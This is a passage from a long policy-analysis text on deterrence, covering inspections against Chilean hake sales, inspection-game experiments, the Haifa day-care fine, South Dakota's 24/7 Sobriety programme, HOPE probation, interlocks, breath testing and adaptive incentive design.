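Before the inspections began, about 43 per cent of vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake. Inspections reduced the share of stalls with fresh hake on display by 18 percentage points, beyond the fall in markets without inspections. When the mystery shoppers also counted hidden fish and fish on ice, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. An evaluator who counted only fresh hake on display would therefore have overestimated the benefit, because the inspections made display a less reliable proxy for sales.

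The results for any kind of hake varied with the type of inspection:

| | Change in stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| All inspections | −13 | $6.05 |
| Varying days | −19 | $4.51 |
| Regular schedule | −6 | $13.11 |
| Once a week | −16 | $4.13 |
| Twice a week | −7 | $17.79 |
| Information campaign | −13 | $4.98 |

The advantage of varying the days is unlikely to be due to chance. It also agrees with the results from Rajasthan, although enforcement was easier for the vendors to avoid than for the drivers. A vendor who meets an inspector at the same market every Tuesday can leave the hake at home on Tuesdays. Vendors did sell more hake at the markets and on the weekdays where they had not met inspectors, but this evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose which of a group's markets to visit.

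Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak put more emphasis on the result for frequency, arguing that regulators can do better by inspecting less often, even when inspections are cheap. The evidence for this is weaker. If frequency made no difference, a gap of nine points would still appear by chance more than one time in four. The researchers also did not specify their tests of the learning model in advance.

Their explanation is believable because of the timing and what the mystery shoppers saw. The two groups of vendors cut their sales about equally at first, and those with more inspections began to sell more only later. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or keeping it on ice. Vendors with iced fish claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban, and inspectors tended to let them off, but many told the shoppers that it was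 fresh. In markets far from any inspections, the shoppers found no hidden or iced hake.

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, frequent inspections did worse only while vendors facing fewer inspections were still learning. Once everyone had learned, more inspections meant fewer sales. This learning period takes up much of the month-long hake ban, but a drink-driving law lasts for decades, so the result is not a reason for police to test drivers less often. In Rajasthan, more frequent moving roadblocks were associated with larger falls in night accidents, though these estimates are also imprecise.

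Drivers and fish vendors also learn different things from being checked. A vendor learns how to get past the inspector, but a drunk driver stopped at a roadblock can do little about the alcohol in his breath, so he mainly learns where the roadblock is. The banned drivers in Sacramento who showed a cancelled licence are more like the vendors. Each time an officer glanced at the card and waved one of them through, the driver learned that the card worked, so more checks of that kind might well make banned drivers bolder.

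### An information campaign that vendors could not dodge

On average, the letters and posters reduced hake sales about as much as inspections did. They lowered v, the profit from selling, by making customers less willing to buy. Vendors in districts that had only the campaign did not hide or ice their hake, presumably because neither would have helped. Hiding hake can keep an inspector from finding it, but it doesn't make customers more willing to buy it.

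Adding the campaign to inspections brought no clear benefit. The Chilean government repeated the campaign in 2016 and ran similar ones for three other species. The campaign was simpler to organise than unpredictable inspections, and officials expected vendors to find new ways around inspections in time. However, inspections on varying days and inspections once a week were the cheapest ways to save a fish, according to the trial's figures. The costs are too close, and the estimates too uncertain, to choose between these and the campaign. The campaign's effect on sales falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

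Shoppers reported larger changes than one would expect from the sales figures. In districts that had only the campaign, they said they had bought hake about half as often as shoppers in comparison markets. Some may have told the interviewer they had followed the letters' instructions when they had not.

This result is hard to transfer to drink-driving because a drunk driver has no customers. The people who could refuse to take part are friends, passengers and bar staff. They can withhold a lift or a drink, but not the whole benefit of the trip. The campaign in western Montana is a closer equivalent, and its effect on deaths was slight.

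### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

The studies in Rajasthan and Chile kept the fine constant, so neither tested Tsebelis's claim that a heavier penalty reduces checks but does not change the rate of offending. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this claim with 196 volunteers at the University of Leipzig, half of whom played potential thieves and half inspectors.

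The volunteers first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one of the thieves, and received 10 if that person had stolen. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Half of the sessions began with the light punishment and half with the heavy one, so that effects of practice would not be mistaken for effects of punishment.

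In the inspection game, the rate of theft should equal the cost of a check divided by its reward, which is 5/10 under either punishment. The rate of checking should equal the gain from theft divided by the punishment, or 5/6 and 5/25. The observed ranges in this table cover the middle half of rounds in each version of the experiment:

| | Light punishment | Heavy punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
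| Theft, observed | 54–72% | 33–52% |
| Checks, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Checks, observed | 48–64% | 31–56% |

Tsebelis was partly right. Inspectors checked less when the punishment was heavier, even though its size did not affect their own payoffs. But they cut their checks by far less than the game predicts, and theft fell by about 20 percentage points, although the game predicts no fall.

These two departures from the prediction are connected. The heavier punishment still deterred some theft because inspectors did not reduce their checks enough to offset it. With the light punishment, they checked a little over half the time, so a thief gained 5 points and lost an average of about 3 in punishment, and most people stole. With the heavy punishment, they checked around 40 per cent of the time, so the average loss rose to about 10 points while the gain stayed at 5, and more than half of people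 stopped stealing.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. They simulated players who mixed sensible calculation with random choice, and the simulation matched the volunteers best when calculation and randomness had about equal weight. This describes the volunteers' behaviour more than it explains it, since the researchers could choose the amount of randomness that fitted. In a separate analysis, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) found that people learn slowly in this game. Each volunteer had only 15 rounds under each punishment, so a longer experiment might have come closer to Tsebelis's prediction.

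Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, changed the inspectors' reward instead of the thieves' punishment in an experiment with 200 people. Larger rewards reduced theft, as the game predicts, but also led to more inspections, which the game does not predict. In both this experiment and the earlier one on punishment, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, as common sense suggests. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, used a different inspection scheme and also found that people adjusted less sharply than the theory predicts.

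The effect of severity is less settled. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) had people decide whether to take money from someone else when a third person might punish them on uncertain evidence. Their decisions depended strongly on how likely they thought punishment was, but not on its size. The punishers had to weigh evidence, whereas a check in Leipzig always revealed the truth. Real drink-driving cases fall between the two, because a breath test is good evidence but a lawyer can still contest it.

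These experiments can show that a heavier penalty leads inspectors to check less often, an effect rarely visible in court records and crash figures. They can't show how large the effect would be among police in a real town. The Leipzig inspectors had no other duties, while patrol officers also have to attend burglaries. The volunteers playing thieves were presumably sober, and they learned after every round whether anyone had checked them. Police catch drunk drivers on so few of their trips that the drivers would probably learn even more slowly than the volunteers did.

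### A fine for late parents

In the best-known experiment on fines, reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed how often parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $3) for coming more than ten minutes late. Late collection at those centres rose to roughly twice its earlier rate. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late at the new rate. Lateness changed little at the four centres that never had a fine.

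The moral cost of an act, called m in the discussion of social norms, helps explain how a fine could increase lateness. Suppose a father values an extra half hour of freedom at $8, and keeping a teacher waiting makes him feel as bad as losing $10. He comes on time. Then the centre introduces a $3 fine, and he starts to think of lateness as a service he can buy. If his guilt falls to the equivalent of $4, the fine and the guilt together come to $7, which is less than the $8 he gains, so he comes late. When the centre drops the fine, his guilt stays at $4, so he has even less reason to come on time.

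Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested an explanation that does not involve guilt. The contract had not said what would happen to parents who were late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. The fine would have reassured them that the worst outcome was a charge of $3, and they would still have known this after the centre dropped the fine. On this account, the parents were learning about the enforcer, much as drivers in Rajasthan did. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict more lateness during the fine and after it.

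Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner objected in *Freakonomics* (2005) that the fine was too small, and supposed that a fine of $100 would have stopped late collection. Gneezy and Rustichini found something similar in a companion paper on rewards, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. Students paid a very small amount per correct answer got fewer test questions right than unpaid students, but students paid a larger amount did better than both groups. The day-care experiment covered ten centres, tried only one size of fine, and followed parents for four weeks after the fine ended, so it shows only that a small fine can backfire.

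Kube and Traxler (2010) studied in the laboratory how legal penalties interact with people's willingness to punish each other for breaking a norm. Legal penalties partly replaced this informal punishment, so there was some crowding out, as in Haifa. But more people followed the norm overall, and enforcing it cost less.

Drunk drivers are less likely than the parents to mistake a penalty for a price. The parents had no official penalty before the fine, whereas drivers already know that drink-driving is a crime, and a conviction usually means losing their licence as well as money. Wagenaar and colleagues found fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes, on average, in the American states that introduced mandatory fines, whereas drink-driving should have increased there if the fines had made it seem like something people could pay for.

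## Programme evaluations: responses that follow the driver's behaviour

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme jails participants for drinking, usually for a night or two. This is much lighter than the sentence many repeat drink-drivers face, but it immediately follows almost every failed test. In *Saving lives and reducing crime*, Kilmer, Midgette and Nicosia (2024) trace the programme to the governor's request for ways to send fewer people to prison. The attorney general, Larry Long, had noticed as a prosecutor that people who kept returning to court were often there because of alcohol. He started a pilot in five counties in 2005.

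### A breath test every morning and evening

A judge orders someone arrested for repeat drink-driving to stop drinking as a condition of release. The person then reports to the county jail or sheriff's office every morning and evening to blow into a breathalyser. Anyone with alcohol on their breath is jailed immediately for a night or two, then resumes testing. Missing a test brings the same penalty. Participants pay for their own tests, originally $1 each. Some wear a bracelet that checks their sweat for alcohol every half hour instead of taking breath tests. The programme does not require treatment.

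A rough calculation shows why one night in jail might deter more than a long sentence. Suppose a driver would pay $200 to avoid each night in jail. If a drunk trip carries a 1 in 200 chance of 60 nights, the expected cost is $60. If the sentence comes a year later and he discounts the future at 50 per cent a year, that falls to $40. If an evening's heavy drinking on 24/7 has an 80 per cent chance of being detected the next morning, the expected cost of a one-night penalty is $160.

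A participant in 24/7 is also better placed to decide, because he chooses whether to have a first drink while he is sober, whereas a drunk driver chooses whether to drive after several drinks. Taking back roads doesn't help him avoid detection, because the programme tests for drinking rather than driving.

In one sense this remains a fixed scheme, but it leaves participants fewer ways to adapt. They can still drink straight after the evening test. The body clears roughly 0.015 percentage points of BAC an hour, so someone at 0.10 per cent at 8 p.m. could be sober before 3 a.m. The programme is therefore better at catching long, heavy sessions than a few early drinks.

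Participants pass nearly all their tests. *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring with Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, 2013) reports that 99.3 per cent of about 3.7 million scheduled breath tests between 2005 and 2010 were clean. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *24/7 Sobriety Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a pass rate of 98.6 per cent for the 13.7 million tests the state had given to 43,040 people by September 2024. But someone on the programme for six months takes about 365 tests, so a failure rate of 0.7 per cent still means two or three failures per person.

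### Fewer arrests, by county and by person

South Dakota's counties adopted the programme at different times, so Kilmer and colleagues could use a difference-in-differences comparison. They found that repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12 per cent and domestic violence arrests by 9 per cent in counties that adopted it, relative to those that had not. The fall in domestic violence arrests suggests that drivers had not just become better at avoiding the police, since that would not have made them less violent at home. The evidence on crashes was mixed.

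A county figure averages over everyone in the county, including people who never joined. Kilmer and Midgette (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence*, estimated the effect on participants themselves. They could not compare participants directly with other offenders, because judges chose who took part, so they used the programme's arrival in each county instead. Suppose a third of a county's repeat offenders join when the programme arrives, and the rearrest rate among all its repeat offenders drops by 4.6 percentage points. If the programme affects only those who join, their risk must have fallen three times as much, about 14 points.

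Frequent alcohol testing lowered the chance of a new arrest or a revocation of probation within a year by an estimated 13.7 percentage points, or 49 per cent. The estimate comes from a study of 16,513 people arrested for a second or third drink-driving offence, according to RAND's *Frequent Alcohol Testing Lowers the Likelihood Offenders Will Be Rearrested* (2020). For those on their third arrest the fall was 52 per cent, according to *Criminal Deterrence*, a summary from APPAM, an American public policy association. The usual penalties had already failed at least twice to deter this group, but they responded to testing at least as much as the others did.

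The programme may have added no benefit after the first year. The reduction was 35 per cent over two years and 26 per cent over three, though both estimates are less certain, and these cumulative figures include the first year's gain. If 39 per cent of comparable offenders had been rearrested or revoked after two years and 53 per cent after three, a gain of 13.7 percentage points in the first year and no further gain would produce the same reductions. That would still be worthwhile, since the first year's gain would not have reversed.

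Some of the fall in revocations could also come from the change in procedure, without any change in behaviour. On ordinary probation, a court that learns of someone's drinking may revoke the probation, whereas under 24/7 the person spends a night in jail.

Claims about deaths need more caution. Kilmer and colleagues' 2024 review reports that the programme was associated with 4 per cent lower mortality at county level, and that participants were about half as likely to die within five years as comparable non-participants. Midgette, Nicosia and colleagues, in *Association of 24/7 Sobriety Programs and Mortality in North and South Dakota*, also found fewer deaths among men. But only about 17,000 people had taken part by 2010, some 2 per cent of South Dakota's population, and people arrested for drink-driving are mostly too young to account for many deaths. Even if no participant had died, it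 is hard to see how total deaths could have fallen by 4 per cent. Something else was probably improving in the same counties, which is also a reason for caution about the arrest results.

Figures without a comparison group are even weaker evidence. Texas A&M Transportation Institute cites a North Dakota finding that 91 per cent of second offenders had no new drink-driving offence on record three years after taking part. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* gives estimates of 300 to 2,000 drunk trips per arrest. At one arrest per 300 trips, someone who drove drunk every week for three years would have about a 60 per cent chance of a clean record.

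### North Dakota and Montana

A programme can succeed because of a few energetic officials where it began, so it matters whether others can copy it. North Dakota started its own version in 2008. Midgette, Kilmer and colleagues (2020), in *A Natural Experiment to Test the Effect of Sanction Certainty and Celerity*, found that drink- and drug-driving arrests fell by 9 per cent in counties where it was running. The estimated fall was 27 per cent before they adjusted for local conditions, including an oil boom that brought young men into some counties over the same years and raised arrests there by 22 per cent. When they randomly shuffled the counties' start dates 1,000 times, only about 3 per cent of the shuffles produced a fall as large as the real one.

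In Montana, 356 of 2,768 people convicted of a second drink-driving offence took part in the programme. Midgette and Kilmer (2021), in *Can novel 'swift-certain-fair' programs work outside of pioneering jurisdictions*, used the same method as in South Dakota and estimated that participation cut drink-driving rearrests within a year by more than 80 per cent. The rearrest figures exclude revocations, so the change in procedure cannot explain the fall. But only 2.5 per cent of participants, about nine people, were rearrested, and the result would not be statistically significant under a stricter test that Midgette and Kilmer mention in a note. It is believable that participation reduced rearrests, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

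The two newer programmes also let people have a little alcohol in their breath, which South Dakota did not:

| | South Dakota | North Dakota | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that counts as a failure | Any alcohol | Above 0.02% | Above 0.02% |
| Tests positive for alcohol | 0.36% | 0.5% | 0.28% |
| Tests missed without excuse | 0.34% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Midgette and Kilmer attribute Montana's lower compliance to the looser threshold. Someone who wants to drink as much as the rules allow has to guess what they will blow several hours later, and the more they drink the worse they guess. With a threshold of zero there is nothing to guess. (Argentina's zero limit may have backfired, but drivers there did not face a test every morning.)

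The table suggests another explanation. Montana's participants failed slightly fewer tests than South Dakota's and missed about 12 times as many. In Montana, officers do not look for someone who misses a test, so the person is not jailed until they turn up. Anyone who has drunk too much can therefore stay away and delay a punishment that is supposed to be immediate. The looser threshold may also contribute, if people who are unsure what their reading would be prefer to skip the test.

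### The same idea on probation

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) gives people on probation, many of them drug users, short and prompt jail stays when they break the rules. A judge warns them at the start that every violation will have consequences. They then take random drug tests, and a positive test or missed appointment typically leads to a few days in jail, after which probation continues. Under ordinary probation, an officer might overlook several violations before a court imposed a long sentence for the last one.

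In 2007 researchers randomly assigned 493 high-risk probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. The results were so good that more than 20 states had adopted similar programmes by 2015. Meanwhile the US government paid for a larger trial, with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The table combines results from the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) and Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that reviews trials of social programmes.

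| | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary probation | Four states, HOPE | Four states, ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of follow-up | 12 months | 12 months | 21 months | 21 months |
| Rearrested | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

HOPE more than halved rearrests in Hawaii and made little or no difference elsewhere. Chance is one possible reason, as Straight Talk on Evidence points out that most large medical trials fail to reproduce the promising results of smaller ones. But chance alone would seldom produce a gap as wide as the one in Hawaii.

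The two trials followed people for different lengths of time, but if people in the four states were rearrested at a steady rate, about 25 per cent of the HOPE group and 28 per cent of the ordinary group would have been rearrested in the first 12 months. The HOPE groups then look much alike, at 21 per cent in Hawaii and 25 per cent in the four states, while the groups on ordinary probation differ widely, at 47 and 28 per cent. This comparison is crude, because Hawaii's officers had picked out the probationers most likely to fail. Still, it suggests that HOPE had much less to improve on in the four states, and the research team there also stressed that the value of HOPE depends on the probation system it replaces.

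Researchers disagree about whether the four states ran the programme properly. Those who ran the trial thought the states generally had, but Humphreys and Kilmer (2020) argue in *Still HOPEful* that some outcomes varied with how well each site carried it out. They also note that drug use fell significantly, a result that the trial's researchers had promised to report but left out of their main article. So the threat of a few days in jail may have changed how people responded to the drug tests without changing whether the police arrested them.

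Revocations are a poor measure of behaviour here because frequent testing uncovers violations that ordinary probation would miss. In the HOPE group, 89 per cent had at least one recorded violation, compared with 82 per cent of the others. The HOPE group also missed fewer appointments, which suggests that they were not behaving worse.

Beliefs about the risk of punishment may explain part of Hawaii's success. In *HOPE II*, Hawken, Kulick and colleagues (2016) followed up the Hawaiian probationers and found that they overestimated this risk. Their probation officers put it lower, and the true risk was lower still. Officers admitted that colleagues used their discretion over missed appointments. Punishment under HOPE was therefore somewhat less certain than its reputation suggested, and a new programme in Texas would start without that reputation. The HOPE group was still doing better than the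 ordinary probation group after about six years, although by a smaller margin. That comparison probably understates the effect, because about 35 per cent of the ordinary group had since moved to HOPE.

Punishment is also more certain under 24/7 than under HOPE. A random test may miss a night's drug use, and a HOPE violation usually has to go to a hearing, whereas a participant who fails a 24/7 breath test is already at the jail. This might be why 24/7 has held up in three states. But nobody has tested it in a randomised trial, and Kilmer and colleagues have themselves called for one. Largely the same group of researchers also produced the main evaluations, and HOPE looked at least as convincing until other people ran it elsewhere.

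The programme may be harder to run in cities. Bainbridge (2019), in *Transferring 24/7 sobriety from South Dakota to South London*, recounts that London piloted a version after its deputy mayor for policing heard about South Dakota's at a forum in Oxford. England and Wales have since adopted it with alcohol-monitoring tags, because sending thousands of people to a police station twice a day is hardly practical. As of 2024, Kilmer and colleagues knew of no rigorous evaluation.

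### Ten sanctions for 100 offenders

A programme can carry out a threat of jail for every failure only if few people fail. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, worked out how an authority with limited capacity could bring failures down to that level.

Suppose 100 people are offending and a county can punish ten of them a month. Offending is worth $10 a month to each person, and being punished costs $50. If the county picks offenders at random, each faces a 10 per cent risk, or an expected punishment of $5, so all 100 carry on. But suppose the county names ten people in advance and promises to punish any of them who offends. Each of the ten would now lose $50 by offending, so they all stop. The county has not used any of its ten punishments, so it can add ten more names each month while keeping the earlier ones, and by the tenth month all 100 people are on the list.

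The gains can last because the risk to each offender depends on how many others are offending:

| People offending | Risk to each | Expected punishment | Worth offending for $10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | $5 | Yes |
| 60 | 17% | $8.33 | Yes |
| 40 | 25% | $12.50 | No |
| 10 or fewer | 100% | $50 | No |

Offending is worth the expected punishment only when more than 50 people offend, so the number of offenders grows if it starts above 50 and falls to zero if it starts below. A temporary increase in punishment can therefore reduce offending permanently. If the county borrowed enough cells to punish 21 people for one month, the expected punishment would rise to $10.50 and everyone would stop offending. It could then return the cells, because ten sanctions are enough to keep offending at zero.

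In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman shows that the order of priority for punishment matters even with two people. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the enforcer can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each expects to lose only $7.50, so neither obeys. If the enforcer announces that he will punish Al if both break the rule, Al obeys. Bob would then be the only offender, so he obeys too, and the enforcer punishes nobody.

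This is almost the reverse of Tsebelis's conclusion. In the inspection game, a fall in offending gives police a reason to leave, and offending recovers. Kleiman and Kilmer's model has offending fall further, because police have more capacity for each remaining offender. Both can be right, depending on what the freed officers do next. If a commander sends them to deal with burglaries, drink-driving in the county recovers as it does in Tsebelis's game. Concentrated enforcement therefore needs police to commit to continuing it after offending falls, just as they would have to keep running a regular roadblock when every driver is sober.

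It also needs people who can be deterred. If ten of the 100 people on the list offend every month whatever happens, they use up all ten sanctions and the other 90 have nothing to fear. In the simulations summarised in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), warnings help because someone who believes the threat never has to be punished to learn that it is real.

Detection is the harder problem for drink-driving. In the model, the county knows who has offended and lacks only the means to punish them. This fits a breath test at the jail door quite well, but on the road, police miss nearly every drunk trip. They could concentrate their patrols on one road until offending there almost certainly led to arrest, but drivers could then switch to another road. Al has no similar way to avoid enforcement aimed at him in the model.

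### Interlocks

An ignition interlock acts sooner than a jail sentence can, because it stops the car from starting when the driver fails a breath test. Most devices also require breath samples during the trip, so a sober friend cannot start the car and then leave. Interlocks clearly work while they are fitted. Randy Elder and colleagues reviewed the research in 2011 and found that rearrests were typically about two-thirds lower among drivers with interlocks than in comparison groups.

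The benefit of an interlock disappears once the device is removed. The South Dakota Attorney General's Office makes this point in arguing for the 24/7 programme, which it prefers, but Elder and colleagues found the same. This makes sense if an interlock works mainly by physically preventing drunk driving. A driver whose car won't start has not decided against driving drunk, so he faces the same decision once the device is gone.

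Drivers mostly get round interlocks by borrowing another car, or by putting off installation and driving without a licence. A few persuade someone else to blow into the device. All of these are possible because the interlock, unlike the 24/7 programme, monitors the vehicle rather than the driver. Some American states have made the interlock more responsive by using its records to keep it on for longer if a driver repeatedly fails tests. To have it removed, he has to stop trying to drive after drinking, which gives him a reason to change his habits.

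### Impounded cars and treatment

Courts turned to the car because so many banned drivers kept driving. Impoundment temporarily takes away the vehicle or its number plates, and *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* lists both among the measures that have proved effective at limiting offenders' driving. Unlike a ban, neither depends on the driver's cooperation, and police can easily spot a car without plates. But the driver may borrow another vehicle, and the penalty can fall on a spouse who needs the car for work. Like an interlock, impoundment limits the opportunity to offend but does not address the drinking.

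Treatment addresses the drinking, with modest results. A meta-analysis described in *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* found that treatment and education reduced drink-driving offences and crashes by 7 to 9 per cent compared with ordinary penalties or no treatment. They worked best when combined with licence loss and follow-up. Suspension complements treatment because it reduces crashes of every kind while it lasts, whereas treatment reduces only alcohol-related crashes but may continue to do so afterwards. Close supervision by a specialist court does not guarantee success. In a randomised trial reviewed in *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders*, offenders sent to a drink-driving court reported as many days of heavy drinking two years later as those who were not.

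### Random breath testing

All of these programmes begin with an arrest, but only 6 per cent of American drivers over the limit in fatal crashes have a recent drink-driving conviction. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports a share of repeat offenders above 30 per cent in older state records that go back seven to ten years. Even at that higher share, a perfect programme for convicted drivers would miss more than half of the problem.

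Random breath testing is meant for all other drivers. Australian police can stop any driver and demand a breath sample without suspecting that the driver has been drinking, and New South Wales has done this on a large scale since 1982. American officers at a checkpoint generally need some sign of drinking before they can require a test. An experienced drinker who speaks clearly and keeps the window half closed may therefore get through an American checkpoint untested, but can escape an Australian test only by avoiding the checkpoint.

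Reviews have found similar effects for both kinds of checkpoint, although one would expect the Australian method to work much better. Ruth Shults and colleagues concluded in 2001 that both typically cut alcohol-related crashes by about 20 per cent or slightly less. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Alena Erke, Charles Goldenbeld and Truls Vaa estimated the fall at about 17 per cent, with larger effects in Australia. Perhaps the two methods have similar effects because drivers fear the roadblock itself and know little about what officers may do there. Most of the underlying studies compared crashes before and after a campaign, so they may have credited the campaign with some ordinary recovery from a bad year. Night accidents also fell by 17 per cent in the randomised trial in Rajasthan, however, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is an illusion.

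Checkpoints lose their effect if drivers find out that the risk of being caught is small. Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 introduced breath tests and a fixed limit, and drink-driving fell sharply at first although penalties had not risen. Midgette and colleagues cite Ross's explanation that the effect faded as people realised how half-heartedly the authorities were applying the law. British drivers had overestimated the risk, much as Hawaii's probationers did. In Hawaii the overestimate lasted for years, perhaps because people on HOPE kept taking tests and seeing others go to jail. A British driver in 1970 could go for years without a breath test, and had less reason to worry after each uneventful trip home from the pub.

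## Adaptive incentive design and its tests on artificial learners

The 24/7 programme responds to every breath test a driver takes, but its rules stay the same when participants find a way round them. When people in Montana began skipping tests, for instance, the scheme did not become any stricter about missed tests. An adaptive incentive scheme revises its own rewards, penalties or checks based on how people respond. Most of the evidence on such schemes comes from mathematics and from experiments on artificial learners, computer programs that change their behaviour according to the rewards they receive.

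### Choosing the rules

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer starts from the behaviour they want and looks for rules that make it the equilibrium. A scheme is incentive compatible if each agent does best by doing what the designer wants.

Suppose three people leaving a pub want the only taxi. The ride is worth $30 to Ann, $20 to Ben and $12 to Cath. The driver wants to take whoever values it most, but doesn't know these values. If he asks for bids and charges the winner her own bid, Ann has a reason to bid less than $30, and may lose the taxi if she misjudges Ben. The economist William Vickrey analysed a different rule in 1961, under which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Ben bids $20, Ann pays $20 whatever she bids above that, so bidding less than $30 can't get her a cheaper ride and might lose it. Ben could beat Ann's $30 bid by bidding $31,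 but he would then pay $30 for a ride worth $20 to him.

This fixed rule never needs revising, because it works whatever the three people think a taxi is worth. A fixed mechanism is also enough if the designer knows the agents well enough to calculate the right penalty. Legislators setting drink-driving penalties have neither advantage, because drivers do not submit bids and nobody knows what a drunk trip is worth to them or how easily they can avoid the police. *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) describes the usual approach, which is to assume some distribution of preferences and build a mechanism, usually a static one, around it. A static mechanism does not adjust if that assumption is wrong.

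### A charge that follows the harm

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose an algorithm that corrects its own mistakes. A planner charges each agent for each unit of some activity, and slowly moves the charge towards the agent's externality, the harm that one more unit does to everyone else:

new charge = (1 − β) × old charge + β × current externality

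Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the charge moves each time.

Suppose factory A stands beside a town and factory B is further away, so all of A's smoke reaches the town but only half of B's. With no charge, A emits 16 tonnes a day and B emits 8. Each factory cuts its emissions by one tonne a day for every $100 per tonne it is charged. Each extra tonne that reaches the town does $80 of harm for every tonne a day already reaching it. At the start 20 tonnes a day reach the town, so one more tonne emitted by A does $1,600 of harm and one more by B does $800. With β at a quarter, the planner sets the first charges at $400 and $200 per tonne.

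| Round | Charge to A, per tonne | Charge to B, per tonne | A's smoke (tonnes) | B's smoke (tonnes) | Harm from one more tonne at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | 16 | 8 | $1,600 |
| 2 | $400 | $200 | 12 | 6 | $1,200 |
| 3 | $600 | $300 | 10 | 5 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $700 | $350 | 9 | 4.5 | $900 |
| Eventually | $800 | $400 | 8 | 4 | $800 |

The charges stop changing when each one equals the harm it is meant to cover. By then the combined cost of smoke damage and cutting smoke has fallen from $16,000 a day to $8,000, the lowest possible total.

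The planner did not need to know what it costs the factories to cut their smoke. The algorithm generally needs some information about each agent's own costs, but not when the public harm is separate from them, as it is here. A planner who knew the factories' costs could have set fixed charges of $800 and $400 from the first day. A fixed charge would also have worked if every tonne did the same harm. The planner needs to learn only because the harm from the next tonne depends on how much both factories emit.

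The charge also needs to move slowly. If the planner immediately set each charge equal to the current externality, the first charges would be $1,600 and $800, and both factories would shut down. With no smoke, another tonne would do no harm, so the charges would drop to zero and the factories would return to full output, and the cycle would repeat forever. A shutdown costs the factories $16,000 a day, exactly what the uncontrolled smoke costs the town, so this scheme is no better than having no charge. Police who leave a road whenever its drivers are sober can set off a similar cycle.

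Maheshwari and colleagues prove that wherever their algorithm comes to rest, the outcome is the best one for society as a whole. Whether it comes to rest depends on several conditions:

- For any fixed set of charges, the agents must have exactly one equilibrium, which shifts smoothly as the charges change, and their own learning must lead them to it.
- The total cost to society must be strictly convex, which means shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.
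- The planner's steps must become vanishingly small compared with the agents' steps. Both must shrink quickly enough to settle down, but slowly enough to reach the right level from any starting point. In round k, steps of 1/k^0.6 for the agents and 1/k for the planner would do.
- The charges must not run off to infinity, and they must head for the right level when the agents have fully adjusted to each change.

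A constant β of a quarter works for the factories because they respond at once and nothing random disturbs them. Maheshwari and colleagues prove only that tolls on a road network will reach the right levels if they start near them.

Their example of two identical roads shows why the planner should measure harm directly. Each road gets slower as more people use it, so journeys take half as long when traffic splits evenly as when everyone uses the same road. Suppose one toll is so high that everyone takes the other road. If the planner tries slightly different tolls and watches journey times, nothing will change, so the planner will have no reason to move the tolls further. If the planner measures congestion instead, it will be high on one road and zero on the other, and the planner will bring the tolls closer together. Small experiments with fines could mislead a legislature in the same way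 if few drivers notice the difference.

The algorithm would be hard to use on drunk drivers, because it needs to observe what each agent does. Police who catch one drunk trip in 200 cannot charge for the other 199. The algorithm also assumes that agents respond to the current charge without thinking about how their behaviour will affect later charges.

### The cost of experimenting

Ratliff and Fiez instead have the planner estimate what the agents want. Suppose the planner knows that factory A should emit 8 tonnes of smoke but not how A responds to charges. A emits 14 tonnes when charged $200 and 10 tonnes when charged $600. If the response is a straight line, the planner can calculate from these two results that the right charge is $800. The planner has to vary the charge to learn this, because charging $600 every day would show only how A responds to $600.

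Estimating the agents' costs takes many rounds when there are several agents and the observations are noisy. Ratliff and Fiez assume that the planner knows the general form of each agent's costs but not the weights. In each round, the planner predicts the agents' behaviour and adjusts its estimates of the weights to reduce the error in that prediction. It then offers the incentives that would produce the desired behaviour if the new estimates were right. Ratliff and Fiez call the aim "asymptotic or approximate incentive compatibility", meaning that the scheme can be wrong at first as long as it eventually becomes right or nearly right.

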